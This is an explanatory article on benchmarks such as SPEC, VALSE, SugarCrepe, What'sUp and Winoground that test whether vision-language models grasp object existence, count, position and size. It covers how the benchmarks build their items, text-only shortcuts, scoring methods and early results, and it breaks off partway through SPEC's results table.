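# Testing whether multimodal models understand object size, position, existence and count

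## What is tested, and which models are tested

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes both images and text as input. Several benchmarks test whether these models can correctly identify whether an object is in an image, how many there are, where it is, how large it is, and which object has which property. A typical item comes from SPEC, a benchmark that Peng, Xie and colleagues introduced in *Synthesize, Diagnose, and Optimize* (2023). The item has three images of the same sheep. In one, the sheep fills at least four fifths of the frame, in another it fills about half, and in the third it is small. Three captions describe the sheep as large, medium-sized or small in the image, and the model has to match each image to the right caption. All three images contain the sheep, so the model can't match them just by recognising it.

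### The concepts

Researchers call these concepts visual-linguistic because they involve both a fact in a picture and the words that describe it. A model may fail to detect that a picture contains four zebras, or it may detect them and still rate "there are six zebras" as highly as "there are four zebras". In *VALSE*, Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues (2021) describe the requirement as grounding, meaning that a number word, a preposition or the word "no" must correspond to what is in the image.

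SPEC ties each of its concepts to a rule that a computer can check.

| Concept | Rule in SPEC | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | No object of the kind, or at least one | A giraffe is or is not in the image |
| Count | One to nine objects | One, two or three snowboards |
| Absolute position | The cell of a 3 × 3 grid that holds the object's centre | A kite in the top-left corner |
| Relative position | Left of, right of, above or below, by the two centres | An elephant to the left of a zebra |
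| Absolute size | Share of the image's area: small up to 20%, medium 40–60%, large from 80% | The sheep |
| Relative size | Ratio of the two areas: smaller up to 0.5, equal 0.9–1.1, larger from 2 | A pizza and a sandwich |

SPEC's size rules leave gaps between categories to exclude ambiguous images, such as one where a sheep covers 30% of the frame and could be called small or medium. Counts stop at nine because larger numbers of objects start to hide one another.

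All these rules apply to the flat picture, so a cup near the camera would count as larger than a car far behind it. Other benchmarks use the same words in another sense. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016) uses scenes of computer-drawn cubes, spheres and cylinders. Each object is small or large whatever its distance from the camera, and one object is behind another if it stands further along the ground in the direction the camera faces. Scores for "size" from two benchmarks may therefore measure different abilities.

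The remaining concept covers properties such as colour and material. With one object, the task is close to recognition. It gets harder with two. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of telling "the black jacket and the blue sky" from "the blue jacket and the black sky". Both captions contain the same words, and the picture contains both colours and both objects, so a model has to match each colour to the right object to choose the correct caption.

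### Dual-encoder models

A dual-encoder model turns an image and a text into two vectors, or lists of numbers, and scores how well they match. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). One network, the image encoder, produces a vector v_I for the picture. A separate text encoder produces a vector v_T of the same length for the caption. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

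s(I, T) = (v_I · v_T) / (|v_I| |v_T|)

Neither encoder has access to the other's input, so the image encoder must fit everything a caption might mention into one vector, including the sheep, its size and its place in the field.

The encoders learn by contrastive training. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet and fed them to the model in batches. A batch of N pairs yields N × N combinations of an image with a caption, of which N are real and N² − N are mismatches. Training raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the mismatches. For image i, the quantity to minimise is

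−log [ exp(a·s(Iᵢ, Tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(a·s(Iᵢ, Tⱼ)) ]

Here j runs over all captions in the batch, and a is a learned scaling factor. The fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption, so the loss falls as that probability rises. A second term does the same for each caption across all the images. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, which makes more than a billion image-caption combinations per step.

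A model like CLIP scores how well a caption matches an image, but it cannot answer a question such as "How many snowboards are there?" Someone has to write the possible answers as captions, and the model picks the one with the highest score. Castro, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023) note in *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* that CLIP's scores are generally used to compare captions for one image or images for one caption. This is why so many of the benchmarks are matching tasks.

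Many research models from the same years added a fusion step. ALBEF, for instance, encodes the image and caption separately, then combines them through cross-attention, which lets each word draw on the relevant parts of the image. These models can also score how well an image and a text match, so the same tests apply to them, even though they are not strictly dual encoders.

### Generative vision-language models

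A generative vision-language model reads an image and writes an answer in words. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides such a model into a vision encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins the two. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each patch that also depends on the other patches. A connector, often a very small network, converts these vectors into image tokens, which have the format the language model uses for words. The input contains these image tokens and the tokens of the question. The language model produces its answer one token at a time, each conditioned on the image, the question and the answer so far.

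*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA, an early model with about the simplest possible connector, a single matrix W. CLIP's image encoder produces the patch vectors Z, and W converts them into image tokens, H = W · Z. The language model therefore receives a grid of vectors, whereas CLIP computes its own matching score from just one image vector. Liu and colleagues first trained only W, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, keeping the encoder and the language model frozen. They then trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers.

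Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write those examples, and the conversations among them include questions about the number of objects, their locations and their relative positions. GPT-4 worked from human captions and the coordinates of boxes around the objects, without seeing the images. So LLaVA's training explicitly covered counting and position, which contrastive training on web captions is not designed to teach.

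Later models use the same overall design with different components. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Google's Gemma 3. An image of 896 × 896 pixels becomes a grid of 64 × 64 patches, or 4,096 vectors. Averaging neighbouring vectors reduces the grid to 16 × 16, so the language model receives 256 image tokens. Each token covers a square of 56 × 56 pixels, so an object smaller than that shares its token with its surroundings.

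Alibaba's Qwen3-VL compresses less at this step. A two-layer network merges each block of 2 × 2 vectors into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). To preserve visual detail, the model also feeds vectors from several depths of the vision encoder into the first three layers of the language model (*Counting Circuits*, 2026). Its successor, Qwen3.5, is trained on interleaved text, images and video, and its position code keeps the two-dimensional coordinates of each image token (*Ovis-Embedding*, 2026).

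### Which kind the tests examined

The tests of 2021–2023 mostly examined dual-encoder and fusion models. SPEC's first results cover CLIP, BLIP, FLAVA and CoCa. *Measuring Progress in Fine-grained Vision-and-Language Understanding* (Bugliarello, Sartran and colleagues, 2023) focused on four fusion models but also tested CLIP and a few early generative models, including Flamingo and BLIP-2. It evaluated even the generative models by their matching scores, not their written answers.

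The assistants that people use in 2026, such as GPT, Gemini, Claude and Qwen, are generative, so a poor result for CLIP in 2023 is not by itself evidence about them. Newer studies test generative models. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), a study of counting, tests nine models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.5 and Qwen3-VL. *Lost in Space?* (2026) runs a 2023 test of left and right on GPT-5 and Qwen.

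Recent papers still test dual encoders. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests CLIP on colour, size, material and quantity. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026) tests seven dual encoders and five generative models, and mentions that the vision encoders of SigLIP 2, a dual-encoder family, are also used in Gemma and Qwen. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder starts with CLIP-style contrastive training before the whole model learns to answer questions. Anything that contrastive training fails to teach an image encoder could therefore limit a generative model too, unless later training teaches it.

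### Why recognition, captioning and retrieval did not settle the question

By 2021 vision-language models scored well on well-known tasks. But object recognition requires only the noun, so a model can do it without understanding size, position, existence or count. The models in SPEC's first trial correctly named the object in the benchmark's own pictures about nine times in ten, yet stayed close to guessing on most of these concepts. The pictures were evidently clear enough, so poor image quality cannot explain the failures. Radford and colleagues had already reported that CLIP counted objects poorly and could be near random at judging the distance to the nearest car in a photo.

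A caption doesn't have to include every fact about an image, so it can be good without giving a number or a position. Standard scores also compare its wording with captions that people wrote, and a caption with one invented object can still share most of its words with them. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) found that these scores did not always reflect how often a model named absent objects. *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2023) cites several studies to show that standard scores penalise such errors too lightly.

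Retrieval, the task of finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption in a large collection, is less demanding than it looks because the wrong candidates usually show something else altogether. Bugliarello and colleagues give the example of a search for something on a sofa that returns a cat below the sofa. An ordinary collection seldom holds both pictures, so a model seldom loses points for missing the difference.

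Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether models need word order and object position to score well on retrieval. They used two standard collections, COCO with 5,000 test images and Flickr30k with 1,000. In some runs they shuffled the words in the captions, so that "the grass is eating the horse" might become "eating the is grass horse the". In others they cut each image into four rows, four columns or nine tiles and shuffled the pieces, which can change where objects are relative to each other. Most models lost only a little accuracy. A model could therefore score well on retrieval while ignoring word order and position. The experiment does not prove that the models ignored them on the intact data. Proving that would take a test in which the right and wrong answers differ only in word order or position.

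The same argument applies to training, because contrastive training is itself retrieval within a batch. Peng and colleagues argue that the pairs in a random batch differ so much that a model can match them by nouns and object categories alone. Even 32,768 random pairs are unlikely to include the same sheep at two sizes, so training does little to make the model encode size.

### From general questions to single concepts

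In 2015, Antol and colleagues published VQA, a visual question answering dataset with free-form questions about images. Almost half of its questions could be answered from the text alone, according to 2016 work that Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues summarise in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption* (2017). Johnson and colleagues give the example "What covers the ground?", which people tend to ask when the answer is snow. They compare such success to that of Clever Hans, a horse in the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching. Wrong answers were also hard to interpret, since one question could require recognition, counting and general knowledge at once.

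CLEVR, released in December 2016, was an early benchmark with separate question types for existence, count and properties. FOIL followed in May 2017 and introduced the foil, a caption changed in one respect so that it no longer fits the image. TallyQA, a set of complex counting questions by Acharya, Kafle and Kanan, dates from 2019. SVO-Probes, which tests verbs, and VALSE came out in 2021, followed in 2022 by Winoground and ARO, the latter by Yuksekgonul and colleagues. VSR and What'sUp, which test spatial relations, POPE, which tests existence, and SPEC all came out in 2023. SPEC was then presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2024.

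## How a test changes one concept and keeps the rest fixed

Peng and colleagues argue that a model's choice between two images reveals nothing about its ability to count unless the images differ only in the number of objects. In their example, the caption is "a photo of two dogs", and the model chooses between a cartoon of two dogs and a lifelike picture of three. If it picks the three dogs, it may have miscounted, or it may have matched the word "photo" to the more lifelike picture. If the caption were "a photo of three dogs", the same preference could explain a correct choice.

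Test designers use hard negatives, which are wrong texts or images that differ from the right one in only one respect. Changing one thing in a picture takes much more work than changing a word in a caption, and for years most benchmarks varied only the text.

### Changing the caption

VALSE pairs each image with a true caption and a foil. For counting, Parcalabescu and colleagues took "how many" questions from an existing question-answering dataset, turned each question and its answer into a statement such as "There are four zebras", and replaced the number to make the foil. The existence items come from the same questions. If the answer was zero, the caption reads "There are no animals shown" and the foil "There are animals shown". The sentence with "no" is true in half of these items, so a model gains nothing by always choosing or avoiding it.

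Small numbers are the most common in training data, so a model might choose them regardless of the image. To test for this, one of VALSE's three counting sets gives every foil a number from 0 to 3 and every true caption a number of 4 or more. A model that favours common numbers does badly on this set, but one that always chooses the larger number would get every item right. The other two sets mix true and false numbers evenly, so always choosing the larger number fails there.

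Parcalabescu and colleagues hid the preposition in a human-written caption and had SpanBERT, a language model that fills gaps in text, suggest replacements of one to three words. In "A cat plays with a pocket knife on a table", for example, "on" could become "underneath". They used a model because swapping prepositions by a fixed rule would produce many odd sentences. They also discarded suggestions that an automatic grammar checker scored below 0.8.

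A changed caption can also remain true. If "A mother scolds her son" describes a picture, "A mother talks to her son" does too, so it cannot serve as a foil. To catch such cases, the researchers used ALBERT, a language model they had trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. For spatial relations, they kept only the foils that ALBERT classified as contradicting the caption.

Finally, three people looked at each image with both sentences, without being told which was the foil. They could answer that only one sentence fitted, that both or neither did, or that they couldn't tell. An item stayed in VALSE if at least two of the three chose the caption alone. 87.7% of the items passed, leaving 535 on spatial relations, 505 on existence and 2,459 on counting.

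### Foils that a text-only model can spot

The human check confirms that a foil is false, but not whether someone could identify it without seeing the image. Parcalabescu and colleagues tested this with GPT-1 and GPT-2, early language models that take no images, by recording which of the two sentences each model assigned a higher probability. The results were close to 50% for most of VALSE. But on spatial relations, GPT-1 picked the true caption 77.2% of the time, compared with 64.3% for CLIP, which had the image. Captions mostly describe ordinary arrangements, so replacing a preposition often makes the sentence less likely, as when "standing on a chair" becomes "standing under a chair".

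Other benchmarks had a worse version of this problem. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined sets such as ARO and CREPE, which used rules to make foils by replacing, swapping or shuffling words. Some foils made no sense ("Sheep is hardwood") and others were ungrammatical ("There is a words"). The researchers scored the sentences with Vera, a model that rates plausibility, and with a grammar checker. Picking the sentence with the higher score beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten benchmark tasks.

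SugarCrepe is their replacement, with 7,512 items. They had ChatGPT write the foils, with instructions to keep them sensible and grammatical. The older rules had turned "Two adult bears play fight in the water" into bears fighting "in the soda", whereas ChatGPT's foil has a flock of ducks fighting in the water. People then removed foils that still fitted the image. In the last step, Hsieh and colleagues calculated two gaps for each item:

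g₁ = Vera(caption) − Vera(foil)

g₂ = Grammar(caption) − Grammar(foil)

A positive gap means that the true caption has the higher score. For every group of items with gaps near (g₁, g₂), Hsieh and colleagues found the group with gaps near (−g₁, −g₂) and discarded items from the larger group until both were the same size. The foil was then as likely as the caption to have the higher score, and both text-only models fell to about 50%. They left out negation because the word "not" would give the foil away.

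Balancing the items against two models did not remove the clues that other models can use. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, surveyed 17 benchmarks and ran a text-only language model on 12 of them. A language model assigns a caption C, made up of the word pieces c₁ to cₙ, the score

log P(C) = Σᵢ log P(cᵢ | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

Every term in this sum is zero or negative, so a longer caption usually scores lower. Some of SugarCrepe's foils add an object or a property to the true caption, which makes them longer. On those items, the language model LLaMA2-13B picked the true caption more than 90% of the time. Dividing each score by the caption's length lowered the model's accuracy on foils with an added object to 16%.

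Besides length, other features of the text helped identify the true caption. People wrote SugarCrepe's true captions, which come from COCO, while ChatGPT wrote the foils. Udandarao and colleagues trained a captioning model partly on COCO and tested it on SugarCrepe without the images. It scored 82.4%, against 72.9% for CLIP. The grammar checker that Hsieh and colleagues had used to balance the dataset scored near chance, at 52.7%, but a closely related checker reached 68.5%.

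On VALSE, the best text-only model averaged 65.4%, slightly above CLIP's 64.0%. It scored 75.6% on spatial relations but 48.6% on counting up to three, where neither number sounds more natural. Because the text alone gives away more answers about position, VALSE is a better test of counting small numbers than of position.

These shortcuts can only make a model look better than it is. A poor result on a benchmark that has them is still evidence against the model, but a good result proves little until someone has run a text-only model on the same items.

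Matching several images with several captions stops a model from scoring above chance by always picking the caption that sounds most natural. Suppose there are K images and K captions, and each caption fits exactly one image. A model that ignores the images chooses the same caption every time, so it is right for one image in K, which is chance level. Likewise, a model that always picks the most lifelike image is right for one caption in K. Udandarao and colleagues recommend this kind of matching for future benchmarks.

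Paired questions partly provide this protection. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) uses one photograph with two questions, such as "Is there exactly one toilet in the image?" and "Are there exactly six toilets in the image?" The correct answer is yes to only one of them, and the model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so always saying yes gets no credit. But because both questions are about the same image, a model could still get both right by assuming that one toilet is more likely than six.

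### SPEC's pipeline

Matching in both directions requires images that differ in one respect. Peng and colleagues produce them in four steps:

1. Stable Diffusion XL, a model that generates images from text, makes pictures of single objects from 80 everyday categories. The prompt asks for "a single and fully visible" object because the generator might otherwise show several, or hide part of one.
2. Grounding-DINO, an object detector, draws a box around the object. SAM, a model that separates objects from their surroundings, then traces its outline. The cut-out goes into a library.
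3. The pipeline places cut-outs on a blank canvas. It can copy, resize, move or omit them, which sets the number, size, position or presence of an object directly.
4. An inpainting model, which fills in missing parts of a picture, paints the background.

The images in a set share part of their background. If the inpainting model painted a new background for each image, the backgrounds would differ as well as the objects. To show a giraffe in several places, the pipeline first paints a small scene around the animal, then moves the two together across the canvas and fills in the rest. The table shows how this works for the other concepts, as explained in the supplement by Peng and colleagues.

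| Subset | Candidates | How the images in a set come to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute size | 3 | Shrink the finished picture and extend the scene around it |
| Relative size | 3 | Add the second object at another size |
| Absolute position | 9 | Move the object with its patch of scenery |
| Relative position | 4 | Add the second object on another side |
| Existence | 2 | Paste the object into a finished scene |
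| Count | 9 | Shrink the picture and paste in another copy |

Each subset has 500 test cases, 3,000 in all. A test case is a set of K images and a set of K captions, where K is the number of candidates in the table. The model has to find the caption for each image and the image for each caption. VALSE, ARO and Winoground have only two candidates at a time, so a random guess is right half the time, compared with one time in nine for SPEC's counts and absolute positions.

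The gaps between SPEC's size classes keep out ambiguous images, which also makes the test easier. An object counts as larger than another if it has at least twice the area, but if the two have the same shape, it may be only about 1.4 times as wide and as tall. The position classes have no gaps between them, so a kite whose centre lies just inside the left-hand column is "left", and one a few pixels further right is "center".

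In the counting images, object size changes along with the count. The pipeline shrinks the picture each time it adds a copy, so the birds in a picture of nine are smaller than the bird in a picture of one. A model could use the size of the birds as a clue to their number.

Peng and colleagues mention that the pipeline combines objects at random, which can put a zebra and a toilet in the same scene. This does little harm in the subsets on relative size and position, because every image in a set shows the same odd pair. The random combinations matter more for existence, where only one of the two images contains the unexpected object.

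### Whether generated images match their labels

SPEC's images need no human annotation, because the pipeline sets each label before an inpainting model fills in the background. In *CIVET*, Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) object that the label could still be wrong if that model adds something. Image generators of this type are known to hallucinate, and an extra bird in the background would turn a picture of three birds into one of four. In *VisMin*, Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues (2024) list SPEC among the benchmarks whose images people did not check.

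Problems with another generated set, VisMin, support the concern. VisMin contains pairs of images that differ in one object, property, count or spatial relation. An automatic filter removed 75% of the images that Awal and colleagues generated. Only 26% of the rest passed the first round of human checks, mainly because the counting and spatial images often looked unnatural.

Newer image generators still have this difficulty. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini to edit pictures, for example by changing an animal's number of legs or putting an object in an unusual place. Two people judged each result without knowing what it was meant to show. They accepted 88.9% of the colour edits but only 38.5% of the spatial edits and 36.4% of the leg-count edits. Some of the rejected images were unclear rather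 than wrong, but count and position were still harder to control than colour.

SPEC is less exposed to this weakness than those figures suggest. To make an image of three birds, it pastes in three cut-outs instead of asking a generator to draw all three, so the generator only has to avoid adding a fourth.

Peng and colleagues defend their images by reporting how often models name the objects correctly. This shows that the objects are recognisable, but a picture with one bird too many would pass the same test. Awal and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They trained CLIP on data from SPEC's pipeline, and it then answered about 87% of SPEC correctly. No model can predict random labelling errors, so such errors are unlikely to affect more than about one answer in eight. A systematic error could still go unnoticed, because the model would learn it during training.

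Only people looking at the images can rule that out. Peng and colleagues made such a check possible by releasing the data in April 2024, and they announced a larger version with higher-quality images. *CounterCount* (2026) includes the check from the start. Its pairs show, for instance, a cat with one tail and the same cat with extra tails. People either confirm the counts or send the pair back for regeneration.

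### Staging photographs by hand

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, built the What'sUp benchmark by photographing household objects in different positions. They used a tripod and kept the camera and lighting almost unchanged. Because they arranged the objects themselves, they knew what was in each picture. The benchmark has 820 photographs in 205 sets of four.

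In about half of the photographs, an object is on, under, to the left of or to the right of a table or chair. The others show two objects of more similar size on a black tabletop, one in front of, behind, to the left of or to the right of the other. Each set shows the same pair in all four arrangements. One set shows a dog both standing on a table and lying under it. A mug is under the table as often as it is on it, so a text-only model scores exactly 25%.

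The labels are very reliable. People with training in language processing correctly answered every item in a sample of 100. Kamath and colleagues placed the objects themselves, so they could avoid doubtful arrangements and did not have to decide where "left" stops applying.

The drawback is the labour, which keeps these tests small. Winoground, which experts assembled from stock photographs, has 400 items. If a model gets half of 400 independent items right, the 95% margin of error is about five percentage points, so small differences between models could be due to chance. For What'sUp, which has 205 sets that are each scored as a whole, the margin is about seven points. More photographs of the same few tables and chairs would not help much, since a result from one household may not hold for streets or crowds.

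Kamath and colleagues therefore added two larger sets of existing photographs, one with 2,687 images and the other with 1,451. These sets are less controlled. An object in an ordinary photograph can be both above another and to its left, which would make two of the four captions true. Each image in these sets has only two captions, which give opposite positions such as left and right, so guessing succeeds half the time. The photographs also mostly show common arrangements, so few have a dog on a table.

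### Drawing every scene

A program that draws simple shapes gives researchers complete control over each scene with very little work. CIVET's scenes are 9 × 9 grids. Each scene in the basic set has a single object with one of four shapes, one of six colours and one of three surface settings (matte, glossy or unspecified). Rizzoli and colleagues place each of these 72 objects in each of the 81 cells, which gives 5,832 scenes. To measure how well a model recognises stars, they average its results over all 1,458 scenes with a star, so every colour and position counts equally.

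To test relative position, CIVET places a yellow star and a yellow triangle in every possible pair of cells, which gives 6,480 scenes. To test relative size, it uses two sizes of shape, the smaller with half the width and height of the larger. Unlike SPEC's birds, an object stays the same size wherever it is placed. Each question comes with a list of answers, and the order of the list varies evenly so that a model does not score higher by always choosing the first option.

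CLEVR, the earlier benchmark of computer-drawn cubes and spheres, also has exact labels. Rizzoli and colleagues object that its scenes are not evenly distributed, that shadows and overlapping objects complicate them, and that some may be in the training data of current models. Using new drawings avoids the training-data risk. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses new drawings, with shapes on a 3 × 3 grid, to make pairs of images that differ in only one feature.

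Even when a test places an object exactly, people can disagree about which words describe its position. CIVET groups its 81 cells into nine equal regions with names such as "top left" and "center". When Rizzoli and colleagues showed people a star in each cell, their answers matched those names only 73% of the time. People tended to use "center" for a narrow strip and to call more of the picture left or right. SPEC divides its images in the same way, so some of the models' errors on absolute position may be disagreements about where a region ends.

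A yellow star on a black background is also very unlike a photograph, so Rizzoli and colleagues repeated part of the test with a zebra, a giraffe and an elephant taken from photographs. The models' scores for position followed a similar pattern, although three animals are a small sample.

A comparison by Wang and colleagues suggests that realism alone may matter less than what the picture shows. They asked Qwen3-VL 32B for the spatial relation between two objects, with the same six possible answers each time. The model scored 80.8% on drawn shapes, 83.2% on realistic images with ordinary arrangements, and 41.2% on realistic images with unusual arrangements. The unusual arrangements conflict with the model's prior expectation, which is what it would answer from general knowledge without looking. A triangle has no usual place relative to a circle, so a test using only drawn shapes would have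 missed this weakness.

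## How answers are scored, and what the first scores showed

For each SPEC test case, a dual-encoder model produces a grid of similarities, one for each image-caption pair. Researchers can compute several different scores from that grid, and the same model can do very badly on one and perfectly on another. Generative models write their answers, so they need different scores.

### Scoring a grid of similarities

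Number the K images and K captions of a test case so that caption Tⱼ describes image Iⱼ. In image-to-text matching, the model picks the caption with the highest similarity to a given image. In text-to-image matching, it picks the image with the highest similarity to a given caption. Peng and colleagues average the results over the set D of test cases:

I2T accuracy = (1/|D|) Σ_D (1/K) Σⱼ h(Iⱼ)

T2I accuracy = (1/|D|) Σ_D (1/K) Σⱼ g(Tⱼ)

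h(Iⱼ) is 1 if the model picks Tⱼ for image Iⱼ and 0 otherwise. Likewise, g(Tⱼ) is 1 if the model picks Iⱼ for caption Tⱼ. Random guessing would score 1/K in either direction, which averages about 27% over the six subsets.

The three sheep from SPEC can serve as an example, with invented similarities:

| Image | Caption "large" | Caption "medium-sized" | Caption "small" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large sheep | 30 | 28 | 25 |
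| Medium sheep | 28.5 | 27.5 | 24 |
| Small sheep | 28 | 26 | 26 |

Each row gives one image-to-text choice. The caption "large" scores highest in all three rows, so the model is right only about the large sheep, and its image-to-text accuracy is 1/3. Each column gives one text-to-image choice. The large sheep scores highest for both "large" and "medium-sized", and the small sheep scores highest for "small", so text-to-image accuracy is 2/3.

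Winoground, whose items have two images and two captions, uses stricter scores. Let sᵢⱼ be the similarity between image i and caption j.

- An item passes the text score if each image gets its own caption: s₁₁ > s₁₂ and s₂₂ > s₂₁.
- It passes the image score if each caption gets its own image: s₁₁ > s₂₁ and s₂₂ > s₁₂.
- It passes the group score if all four inequalities hold.

The final score is the share of items that pass. Random similarities pass the text score 25% of the time, because two choices must both be right. SPEC counts each choice separately, so its chance level with two candidates is 50%. To pass the group score, the two correct similarities must be the two largest of the four, which happens by chance one time in six (16.7%). Bugliarello and colleagues list the chance level as 12.5%, which is too low if the four similarities are independent.

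The group score extends to larger sets. For the sheep, all six choices would have to be right, so the model gets zero.

### Do group scores understate what models know?

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that they do. Their alternative, GroupMatch, considers every way of giving each image a different caption and adds up the similarities for each. The model passes if the correct assignment has the highest total:

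Σᵢ sᵢᵢ > Σᵢ sᵢ,π(i) for every other assignment π

There are six possible assignments for the sheep. The correct one has the highest total, 30 + 27.5 + 26 = 83.5, so the grid that scored zero before now gets full marks. The second-highest assignment, which swaps the captions of the large and medium sheep, totals 28 + 28.5 + 26 = 82.5.

The reason is that the caption "large" has a high similarity to every picture. Its column averages 28.8, compared with 27.2 for "medium-sized" and 25 for "small". Every assignment uses each caption exactly once, so a bonus that a caption gets with every picture raises all the totals equally and doesn't change the ranking. Subtracting each column's average has a similar effect, and each of the three images then scores highest with the right caption. The similarities did reflect the size of the sheep, but the generally higher scores for "large" hid this.

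This happens with real models too. On Winoground, SigLIP-B16, a dual-encoder model, had a group score of 10.25% and a GroupMatch score of 67%. On ColorSwap, a benchmark of colours and word order, the two scores were 30.33% and 88%. Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1, measuring similarity as the probability that it would answer "Yes" when asked whether the image shows the caption. Its Winoground score rose from 69.75% to 91.38%, above the 85.5% estimated for people.

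Part of each rise is due to an easier test. With random similarities, the chance levels are

P(group score) = (K − 1)! / (2K − 1)!

P(GroupMatch) = 1 / K!

For two pairs, the new score raises chance from one in six to one in two. SigLIP-B16 rose from 10 to 67, moving from six points below chance to 17 points above it. That is a real improvement, but much smaller than the difference between the raw scores. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the 2022 human estimate uses the old score, and people would also do better if they could use the fact that each caption fits exactly one image.

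That fact makes the task much easier. For two pairs, the GroupMatch condition is the same as s₁₁ − s₁₂ > s₂₁ − s₂₂, so the model only has to lean towards the first caption more strongly for the first image than for the second. It can choose the wrong caption for one image on its own and still pass, because a strong enough preference for the right caption on the other image determines both matches. Someone who asks about a single photograph supplies no second image to compare it with, so the model in the sheep example would tell that person that a small sheep is large.

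Zhu and colleagues tested how much scores depend on knowing which images and captions belong to the same group. They pooled all the images and captions in a benchmark and looked for the best overall assignment of captions to images. SigLIP-B16 fell from 67% to 44.4% on Winoground and from 81.5% to 39.6% on MMVP-VLM, another benchmark of paired images, but stayed at 88% on ColorSwap. A model that always found the right pair of captions but chose between them at random would score 50%, so only the ColorSwap result shows that SigLIP-B16 can tell the captions in a pair apart. Even the pooled test assumes that every caption fits one image.

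Zhu and colleagues also use the assignments as training data. Their method fine-tunes the model on the test groups where the best assignment wins by a wide margin, then repeats this, lowering the required margin each round. After ten rounds, SigLIP-B16 reached 72.5% on Winoground. The method doesn't need the correct answers, but it needs the test items in advance. Knowing the groups can't explain all the gains, because scores also rose on What'sUp, where each photograph has four captions and elimination between images is impossible. The largest gain there was 85.7% relative to the starting score.

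GroupMatch is a reasonable measure of whether the similarities contain information about size or position, while image-to-text accuracy is closer to what a user would get from the model. A group score near zero is weak evidence that a model lacks that information.

### Scoring written answers

For yes/no questions, accuracy is the share of correct answers. Many studies also report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct. Recall is the share of questions whose true answer is "yes" that the model answers correctly.

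F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If half the true answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" has 50% accuracy, 50% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F1 of 67%. Answering by coin toss also gives 50% accuracy, but an F1 of only 50%. An F1 score can therefore look respectable even when the model has not used the picture, unless the study also reports how often the model answered "yes".

Random guessing on a multiple-choice question with M options and one correct answer succeeds with probability 1/M. The options also help the model by ruling out all other answers. In *SpatiaLab* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning with 1,400 questions about realistic scenes, scores fell by around 10–25% when models had to answer without options. The best model without options, GPT-5-mini, scored 40.93%. People scored only 64.93%, so some of the difficulty probably lies in the questions or the marking.

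Counts have two common scores. If nₖ is the true number in picture k, and aₖ is the model's answer, then over N pictures

exact match = (number of pictures with aₖ = nₖ) / N

mean absolute error = (1/N) Σₖ |aₖ − nₖ|

Exact match and mean absolute error can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose three pictures show two, five and nine birds. A model that answers 3, 6 and 8 has an exact match of zero and a mean absolute error of 1. A model that answers 2, 5 and 21 has an exact match of 67% but a mean absolute error of 4, because its last answer is off by 12. Neither score has a natural chance level when the model can write any number, so a useful comparison is a program that always gives the most common count.

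### VALSE's first results

Parcalabescu and colleagues tested five models on VALSE in 2021. Their pairwise accuracy counts an item as correct if the caption gets a higher matching score than the foil, so chance is 50%. The counting column below is for the set with a balanced mix of numbers.

| Model | Existence | Counting | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 66.9% | 62.1% | 64.3% |
| LXMERT | 78.6% | 62.2% | 60.2% |
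| ViLBERT | 65.5% | 58.6% | 57.2% |
| ViLBERT 12-in-1 | 95.6% | 76.7% | 67.7% |
| VisualBERT | 39.7% | 48.2% | 39.7% |

Parcalabescu and colleagues concluded that existence was almost solved, but that no model could reliably handle the other tests. The first conclusion holds for only one model, ViLBERT 12-in-1, which was trained on labelled data from many tasks. CLIP was wrong about existence a third of the time. On spatial relations, all five models did worse than the text-only GPT-1.

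LXMERT's counting results show the bias toward small numbers that VALSE's designers had expected. The model scored 69.2% when both numbers were between 0 and 3. When the true number was 4 or more and the foil was smaller, its score fell to 42.6%, below chance.

Parcalabescu and colleagues also had the models classify each sentence separately as a match or a mismatch. This is harder than ranking two sentences, because a model that gives the caption a 90% probability of matching and the foil 80% ranks them correctly but still classifies the foil as a match. Under this stricter score, ViLBERT 12-in-1 dropped from 67.7% to 53.4% on spatial relations, but only from 95.6% to 89.0% on existence.

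### SPEC's first results

SPEC's table followed in 2023. Each cell below gives image-to-text accuracy and then text-to-image accuracy, in per cent.

| Subset | Chance | CLIP | BLIP | FLAVA | CoCa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute size | 33.3 | 42.5 / 36.1 | 43.3 / 42.7 | 37.3 / 37.2 | 39.1 / 36.1 |
| Relative size | 33.3 | 34.4 / 33.4 | 33.2 / 32.5 | 32.9 / 32.3 | 33.6 / 33.3 |
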